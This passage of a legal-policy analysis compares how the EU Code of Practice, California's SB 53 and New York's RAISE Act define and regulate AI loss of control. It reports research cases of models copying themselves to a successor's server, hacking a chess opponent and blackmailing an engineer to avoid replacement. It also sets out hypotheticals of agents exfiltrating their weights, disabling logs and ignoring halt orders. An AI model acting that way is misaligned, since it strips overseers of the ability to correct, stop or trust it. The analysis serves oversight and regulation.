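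The December draft also merged the separate category for automated AI research into loss of control. The drafters were concerned that a model able to speed up such research could lead to unpredictable new models. Combining the two makes sense because when one model builds another, people may lose control of a model they never tested or even knew about.

The most legally significant change also came in December, when signatories had to commit to treating each risk on the main list as systemic. A company could no longer decide that loss of control was far-fetched and leave it out of its assessment.

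### The final definition

The final text describes loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial site by one of the drafters that reproduces the text). The "or" means that losing any one of these abilities is enough. If engineers can still switch a model off but retraining no longer changes its behaviour, they have lost the ability to modify it. "Reliably" broadens the description further, because people cannot reliably shut down a model that obeys most shutdown commands but not all of them.

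The March draft had covered only an inability to control that might result in large-scale safety or security threats or other systemic risks. The final definition drops this condition. Read literally, it covers a shop's chatbot that keeps offering discounts after its operator has told it to stop. A recital deals with this by requiring signatories to resolve doubts about the list by considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chatbot therefore falls outside the category, but only after a judgement about scale that is not part of the definition.

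The Code lists eight sources from which the risk may emerge:

- Misalignment with human intent or values: the model pursues something other than what people wanted, or disregards what they value, such as fundamental rights.
- Self-reasoning: it can reason about itself and its surroundings, and may recognise when someone is testing it.
- Self-replication: it can make working copies of itself.
- Self-improvement: it can make itself more capable.
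- Deception: it misleads people, for example by doing badly on purpose in a test.
- Resistance to goal modification: it works against attempts to change what it pursues.
- Power-seeking behaviour: it tries to gain resources, access or influence that people did not mean it to have.
- Autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems: it does AI research without people directing the work.

Unlike the G7's phrase "training other models", the last item excludes most routine work, because of the word "autonomously".

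None of the eight is itself a loss of control. A company whose model deceives a tester can usually still shut the model down, but it must consider the deception when judging how likely a loss of control is.

### A model on its way to the market

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell it as an agent that maintains customers' software. The company has signed the safety and security chapter.

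The provider first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risks. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model is above the Act's threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

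The company must then identify the model's systemic risks. For most risks, it must determine whether they exist and are systemic, but it must always include four, one of which is loss of control.

The Lyon company writes scenarios for each risk. Under the Code, it can decide how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are "appropriate". It writes two for loss of control. In one, the agent has access to a customer's cloud account and copies itself to a second server so that nothing can interrupt a job. In the other, the company's engineers use the model to write training code for its successor, and the model alters the code so that the successor will have the same goals as the current model.

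The company also has to gather outside evidence, such as research papers and records of past incidents, and test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The tests cover the model's capabilities, its propensities and the tools it can use. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must give the model the kind of tools it will have when customers use it, and guard against it hiding its abilities. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

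The testers tell the model to copy itself to a new server, and it succeeds in seven attempts out of ten. They then give it 500 long maintenance jobs without mentioning copying. It never copies itself, but in four jobs it switches off the log that records its actions. The first result shows a capability and the second a propensity, although four cases in 500 are weak evidence of what the model would do in a million jobs. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found none who were qualified, or can show that the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

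The company uses these results and its scenarios to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

The estimate feeds into a decision based on risk tiers, which are mandatory for the four specified risks. Tiers must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and the company must include at least one that the model has not reached. The Lyon company sets three, and its model has reached only the lowest, at which a model can copy itself if someone prompts it and supplies a server. At the middle tier, it can find and pay for the server on its own. At the highest, it can do so without the company's monitors detecting it.

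Companies may add propensities to their tiers but do not have to, so the four disabled logs need not affect which tier the model is in. A propensity measure such as xAI's benchmark for lying under pressure could supplement a capability tier but not replace one. The company must still consider the logs when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the model may become more capable after release, or a safeguard may fail.

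If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The Lyon company decides that four disabled logs are too many. It moves the log to a computer the agent cannot reach, has a second system check the agent's actions, and releases the model to a small group of vetted customers first. The company chose the tiers, ran most of the tests and decided what was acceptable, and no official has to approve the release.

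The Code's security rules are relevant to the copying scenario. The company must keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights, set up alerts for copying to any other device, and use sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that limit what the model can reach. The glossary's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

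A company is exempt from the security rules if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for loss of control, since a weaker model could still copy itself out of the company's systems. Even for an exempt model, the company must adopt safety mitigations.

### The Model Report and the first incident

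By the time the model goes on sale, the company must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning, for instance if customers began letting the agent rent servers. It must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can see how the model behaved. It must also state whether it uses the model to develop or oversee other models, which matters for its second scenario. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company usually has to update the report every six months.

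An AI agent might copy its own weights to a server that nobody at the company rented, so that it can finish a job after a scheduled shutdown. If engineers found the copy and deleted it within an hour, the company might not have to report the incident under the Act alone, since nobody came to harm. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning that their model was involved. A company that did not want to report could argue that the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's, but the Code's drafters explicitly named this kind of incident as an example.

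The Lyon company must file its first report within two days if the incident causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if it causes a death, and 15 days if it causes other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the cause within 60 days after that.

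If the sandbox had stopped the agent, the event would count as a near miss under the Code. The company would not have to file an incident report, but it might have to update its Model Report and reassess its Framework.

The procedure is better suited to models that a company sells than to models it keeps for internal use. The March draft asked signatories to consider notifying the AI Office if they began significant internal use of a very capable model that they did not intend to sell in the EU. The final chapter does not include this request.

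### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by the time the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the provisions on loss of control but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's own framework has nonetheless covered loss of control since 2026.

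A company that has not signed the Code still has to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, and must show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. In practice, a non-signatory that ignored loss of control would have to explain why, even though it never agreed to the list. The Code's drafters wrote in December 2024 that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every company, and that their list might belong in official guidelines instead.

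According to the Code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the public may see much less than the AI Office does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

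The experts who wrote the safety chapter doubted that the Commission was ready for this. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was responsible for following frontier developments. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They therefore urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models. If the AI Office has to read hundreds of reports, it will probably examine few of them closely, and each company's own judgement of what is acceptable will matter more.

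### Is the category speculative?

NTIA set loss of control aside as speculative in July 2024, before the Code was published. If that judgment still holds, European companies are paying for tests and reports on something that may never happen.

In December 2024, the drafters published their criteria for selecting risks. They looked for risks that could materialise quickly or be hard to reverse, that companies could assess themselves, that someone had already shown how to test in part, and that major international documents recognised. The final Code adds the precautionary principle, especially for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data.

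Loss of control does well on most of these criteria. It would be hard to reverse, and ARC had tested GPT-4 for self-replication in 2023. Its recognition in international documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because documents that borrow from one another are not independent findings. The drafters named the G7 code, whose item on self-replication came largely from the White House commitments, and the interim edition of the review that Bengio leads. They removed the practical criteria from the March draft because the criteria might change and could depend on a company's circumstances, so the final text lacks much of the reasoning a sceptic would want to check.

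Sceptics have a better case that the category is vague than that it should not exist. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, take the threat seriously but warn that policymakers lack a definition they can act on. They note that the Code does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, so it can cover events from which people recover. Without agreed degrees of severity, officials may raise the alarm over minor failures, and the public may then dismiss the subject as remote. This could happen if a newspaper reported that an AI had escaped in Lyon, when the engineers there had deleted the copy within an hour.

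### Are the tests good enough?

Companies and other commenters told the drafters that there were too few competent outside evaluators. The drafters responded in the March draft with a grace period until November 2025, and in the final Code they replaced the date with an exemption for companies that search early and find no one qualified. A company that uses the exemption has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The exemption is a reasonable answer to a shortage, but it can leave companies without outside evaluation where evaluators are scarcest.

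Even with better evaluators, a more basic problem would remain. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody yet understands well enough how particular capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They propose concentrating on things people can decide: where a system operates, which resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. On this view, the Lyon company would learn more from asking whether a maintenance agent needs permission to create servers at all than from its 500 test jobs.

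The Code covers part of this, since it lists tool access and human oversight among the sources of risk and requires sandboxes. But its tiers rest on capabilities, which Stix and colleagues consider poorly understood. The drafters acknowledged this by requiring state-of-the-art methods instead of fixed tests, so that the standard rises as the science improves, and by adding the safety margin to allow for what tests miss. However, a company can still comply using poor tests if nobody has better ones.

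Testing the model alone can also miss failures that arise from the way people use it. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering that treats a system as a set of controls, and they note that each AI in it may work as its developers trained it to and still contribute to an accident. In the Lyon example, the agent might follow its instructions while a customer's staff rely on its summaries and never look at the servers. The Code asks companies to consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it, but its duties concern models, and the company in Lyon does not control how its customers work.

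### The risks that the drafters left optional

Discrimination was a main risk in the first two drafts, but the March draft made it optional, along with other risks to fundamental rights. Carey thought this showed a preference for dangers that engineers can measure. The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports his view, because it lists fundamental rights alongside public health and safety but does not mention loss of control.

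The drafters replied that these risks were serious but better handled by other laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules on high-risk uses. They also pointed out that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. This argument is sound for a loan-scoring program, which can discriminate even if little computation went into it, and whose maker has duties under Article 14. It is less convincing for a bias that thousands of products inherit from one large model, an example given in the December draft, because only the model's developer can correct that bias at the source.

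The final Code goes somewhat further than the March draft. When signatories compile their own list of possible systemic risks, they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and they must describe in the Model Report how they did so. A company can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk and assess it no further, but it must set tiers for loss of control and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

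## California's SB 53: a model that evades its developer's control

On 8 July 2025, two days before the European Commission published its Code, Scott Wiener rewrote a California bill on whistleblowers and public computing to cover the most powerful AI models. Governor Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, on 29 September. The law lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a catastrophic risk can arise. It also requires developers to report some losses of control to the state, but it does not let the state block a model's release.

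### From the veto to the new bill

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a working group on frontier models. Its leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would harm academic research. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and outsiders would check their claims.

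In its July analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the group's warning that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviour, including ways around oversight mechanisms. The group concluded that oversight should therefore extend to companies' internal testing. It also advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. Evading control is clearly a marginal risk, since a search engine can't do it.

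Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the committee collected what was available. A boat-racing program had learned to score points by driving in circles and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race. A model due for replacement had copied its code to the computer meant for its successor. Models losing at chess had tried to hack their opponent. In a staged test, Anthropic's Claude 4 had blackmailed an engineer who was about to replace it. All of this happened in research settings, and the committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the extent of the risk.

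The legislature worded the findings at the start of the bill more cautiously as it advanced. The July version referred to "growing evidence" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, while the enacted version says "there is concern" that they could. Like the recitals in an EU law, these findings create no duties.

The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 before Wiener added the safety provisions, according to the committee. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the working group's report gave him the go-ahead to add them. When the bill returned on 13 September, the Senate voted 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

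### What changed between July and September

The Assembly committee strengthened the bill with Wiener's agreement. Amendments in early September then narrowed it to address opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

| | July, with the committee's amendments | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Evading control | One of four "dangerous capabilities" | One of three routes to catastrophic risk |
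| Crimes by a model | With "limited human intervention" | With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | If it causes death, injury or property damage | If it causes death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer as a reportable incident | Whenever it happens outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |
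| Reaching one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developer must disclose whether it has this | Not mentioned |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

The July version of the bill listed evading the control of a developer or user among a model's possible "dangerous capabilities". Under duties the committee attached to that term, developers would have had to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, say publicly whether a model had reached one, and tell the attorney general the first time a model did. A model able to escape control could therefore have triggered a report before anyone estimated how many people it might kill.

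By 11 September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again, amendments had folded this definition into "catastrophic risk". Under the law, a model's ability to evade control now matters only if it could contribute to catastrophic harm. A developer must still describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, but it can argue that its model's ability to evade control would never do that much damage.

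The same merger narrowed the coverage of cyberattacks. In July the list included any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". In the enacted law a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack does not count under this provision, because the gang is supervising the model. SB 1047 would have covered it.

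The shutdown amendment, which was left out of the enacted law, would have required a developer to describe how it would respond to a critical incident, including whether it could "promptly shut down copies" of the models it owned and controlled. The committee stressed that the amendment required only disclosure, unlike SB 1047, which would have required developers to build the capability. The amendment also exempted models whose weights are public. The enacted law requires a developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical incidents but doesn't mention shutdown, so a company could comply without making clear whether it can stop its own model.

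### The definition of catastrophic risk

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

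- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information the public could find elsewhere in similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

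Because the definition concerns a risk, a developer has duties under it even if nobody has been hurt. The limit to a "single incident" could exclude a fraud that an agent carries on for months. The July print also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have suited such a fraud. The imagined investment fund in San Diego, whose agent took $620 million over eight months, would have been a plausible case under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it would fall short of the billion-dollar threshold, and the developer could also argue that eight months of separate lies are not a single incident.

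### Why evading control needs no crime

SB 53's provision on unsupervised conduct is based on SB 1047's autonomy clause. It lists fewer crimes but, like the 2024 bill, does not specify what state of mind a court should attribute to a model.

SB 53's provision on evading control does not require a crime, for good reason. Criminal law describes wrongs that people do to one another, and it has no close counterpart for a machine that ignores an order to stop. An employee who disobeys her manager usually commits no offence. If the legislature had required a crime here too, a model could have escaped its developer and caused a disaster by accident without meeting the definition.

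Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to distribute computing power among its systems. When staff order the agent to halt for maintenance, it treats the order as an obstacle to its task and moves its work to servers reserved for intensive-care monitors. The monitors fail, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries. A prosecutor would struggle to find murder or assault in this, because the agent's records show only an attempt to finish a job. The third route still fits, because the agent evaded its user's control.

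The high harm threshold limits which evasions of control count as catastrophic risks, much as the list of crimes limits which unsupervised conduct does. Without the threshold, a chatbot that kept talking after a user told it to stop would pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

Conversely, an agent that nobody watches might take only the other route, extorting money from a thousand companies without evading anyone, because nobody tried to control it.

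SB 53 does not define "evading," and the words "developer or user" leave its scope uncertain. In the hospital case, the developer might still have been able to shut the agent down within a minute. The route would apply anyway, because losing the user's control is enough, so it can cover events well short of a model that no one can stop. It is less clear whether the route applies when a user persuades a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. The model then escapes the developer's control by obeying the user. The wording arguably covers this, though it is closer to misuse than to the danger the working group described.

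### The incidents a developer must report

SB 53 separately defines a "critical safety incident", which determines when a developer must contact the state. The definition covers four kinds of incident. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The other two concern control of the model.

The first of these is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law does not define loss of control, but this branch has a much lower harm threshold than catastrophic risk. In the hospital example, the developer would have to report the incident even if the agent had hurt only one patient. Property damage doesn't count, so this branch would not apply if the agent had destroyed $900 million of medical records and injured nobody. The July version would have covered that case.

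Deception is the only branch that does not require harm to anyone. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, rather than only against a customer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, developers would have to report every test that found deception, which would give them a reason not to look for it. The exception depends on the purpose of the test. It covers a test in which engineers instruct a model to hide its actions to see how well it can. It does not apply if they are measuring the model's programming skill and find that it has switched off its activity log and lied about doing so.

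Even then, the developer might not have to report. It must judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and a model disabling a log during a programming test may look trivial by that measure. This condition spares the state hundreds of minor reports, but it leaves the decision to a company that would rather not report, at the stage when a warning would be most useful.

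### Risks inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the EU's rules may not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. A large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

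Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment. That office normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish the assessments, not just summaries. Business groups still objected to the confidential summaries, arguing that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal them.

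The word "any" weakens the duty. The law does not specify what an assessment must contain or which models it must cover. It requires a company to publish a method and follow it, so a company whose method lacks detail will produce summaries that lack it too.

### Duties and penalties

SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order and SB 1047, and counts computation used in later training as well as in the original run. Anyone who trains or begins to train a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

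| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; only large ones must summarise risk assessments | At or before release |
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
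| Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk |

Developers must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted developers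 to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

The same groups had a better argument about the revenue test. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. A model that evades a small firm's control can do as much damage as one that evades a large firm's, yet the law does not require the small firm to publish a framework.

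Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it competition would push companies to reduce their safety programmes. A company can now be sued in California for ignoring its safety framework, which under the Seoul pledge was enforced only by the risk of embarrassment. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented the leading developers from weakening their pledges to pause.

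### The first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The public can see developers' frameworks. SB 53 may have encouraged Meta and OpenAI to cover loss of control in theirs, although the EU's Code may have done the same.

Incident reports are much harder to see because they are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries on internal use and whistleblowers' reports. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even these may be redacted. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised and aggregated information. Until then, unless a company discloses its own incidents, outsiders can't tell whether none have happened or none have been reported.

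Enforcement is also difficult to judge from outside. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. It also quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Private citizens cannot sue over a breach, though employees can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which excludes many of the outside testers most likely to notice a model deceiving its developer.

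In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. SB 53 does have a gap here, because such a break-in may injure nobody and so fall outside its provision on loss of control.

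Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still described California in November as making its initial choices about how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some of them have a stake in the law's success, including Cuéllar, who co-led the working group and has since joined Anthropic. They nevertheless concluded that the state needs enough information on serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models.

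Rules on who may act as an AI auditor would help with evaluation only to a limited extent. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved in testing a new model, but it does not require developers to hire any. Unless a law requires developers to commission audits, as the July version of the bill would have done from 2030, better qualified auditors will still depend on invitations from the companies they examine.

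From 2027, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. This review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incidents, so any change to the wording on control would have to start in the legislature.

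## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers frontier models, on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act had much in common with SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would replace most of it with text from SB 53, which they did in early 2026. Illinois adopted the same definitions in July 2026. California, New York and Illinois now all list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a catastrophe could happen.

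### The text of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train models above 10^26 operations. It defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. As in SB 1047, the crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

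Escaping control was not one of the routes to critical harm. If the hospital agent in the SB 53 example had injured 100 patients after ignoring the order to halt, the state would still have had to show something like gross negligence in the agent's conduct.

Evasion of control did appear in the testing duty. Before deploying a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol describing in detail how it would test whether the model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The testing clause in a March 2025 copy of the bill from the New York State Senate lacks those words and covers misuse, modification and the creation of other models. Wiener's rewrite of SB 53 used nearly the same phrase less than four weeks after the New York vote. California may have borrowed the wording from New York before New York used it again as part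 of a definition.

The bill also required developers to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours. These included the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", a phrase from SB 1047. An incident counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not it hurt anyone.

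Finally, the bill barred a developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluating it. The ban would therefore have covered a company that used a new model for its own accounting before offering it to customers.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors often negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed. The governor signs the original, and legislative leaders then introduce the agreed changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025), no rule obliges the legislature to follow through, though no legislature has yet failed to. Hochul has demanded changes to about one bill in seven.

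In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its text crossed out and replaced by a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to people who had seen the document, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The public argument for the change was consistency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes a statement describing the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Julie Samuels of the trade group Tech:NYC also defended alignment with California, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. President Trump had just signed an order against state AI laws, which gave states some reason to present a common position.

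Technology groups also urged Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). NetChoice, a trade association, and the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, had already failed to stop it in the legislature. The network had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York (Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). Alphabet and Meta concentrated their own spending on bills of this kind (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying*, 2025).

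Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, attacked one of the bill's sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. It said in an advertisement that the act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". The committee also donated to Hochul's re-election campaign, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Supporters of the bill held a fundraiser for her too. The American Prospect's sources suspected her of delaying to get as much as possible from both camps, and the magazine concluded that she had sided with the industry.

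Legislators won back some of what Hochul's proposal had removed. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists the gains: the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to California's 15 days, a new state office for AI, and two changes to the duty to publish a safety framework. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, where California requires them to describe how they "approach" them. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's other sponsor, called the result the strongest law in the country. The New York Law Journal (2025) argued that it "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53, which is true of the wording about control.

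Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For the three months in between, both sides had already agreed to replace the signed law, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the old threshold of 100 deaths beside the new office and lower penalties. The table compares the June bill with its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

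| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | More than $100 million spent on training computation | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Crimes by an unsupervised model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft; cyberattacks also count |
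| Evading control | Developers must describe how they test for it | One of three routes to catastrophic risk |
| Behaviour no user requested | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not a separate kind of incident |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

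### What the control language gained and lost

The final definition covers a runaway model better than the June version did. As in California, the state would not have to match the hospital agent's conduct to a crime. The law also adds SB 53's requirements that developers report incidents of loss of control and deception, and submit summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally.

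The final law no longer covers some incidents that come before any injury. For example, a developer's coding agent might copy its weights to a rented server over a weekend to continue a long job, and an engineer might find and delete the copy on Monday morning. The June bill would have treated this as both an escape of model weights and behaviour that no user requested. If the episode demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, the developer would have had until Thursday morning to report it. Under the final law, the removal of weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. The provision on deception might still apply if the agent had suppressed an alert to hide the copy, subject to the same test of catastrophic risk as in California. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the copy within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

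The ban on releases was the only provision under which the state could have kept a model off the market. Opponents reasonably objected that it let the attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk," which the bill did not define. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* called this "extraordinary discretion." Developers must now describe how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. The June bill also allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, but the final penalty clause mentions only fines.

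The ban would have been less useful against loss of control than it looks, because it relied on the narrow definition of critical harm. If tests showed that a model often ignored orders to stop, New York could have blocked it only by arguing that this behavior made a weapons disaster or a large-scale crime unreasonably likely. The ban would have been much stronger with the final definition, but neither version of the act contained both.

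Replacing the computation-cost test with a revenue test also changed which companies the law covers. A start-up that spends $300 million on training and has $50 million in annual revenue would have been a large developer under the June bill. Under the final law, it must report incidents but does not face the main penalties. Route Fifty notes that the cost test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, which generally have lower revenues.

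### What New York kept

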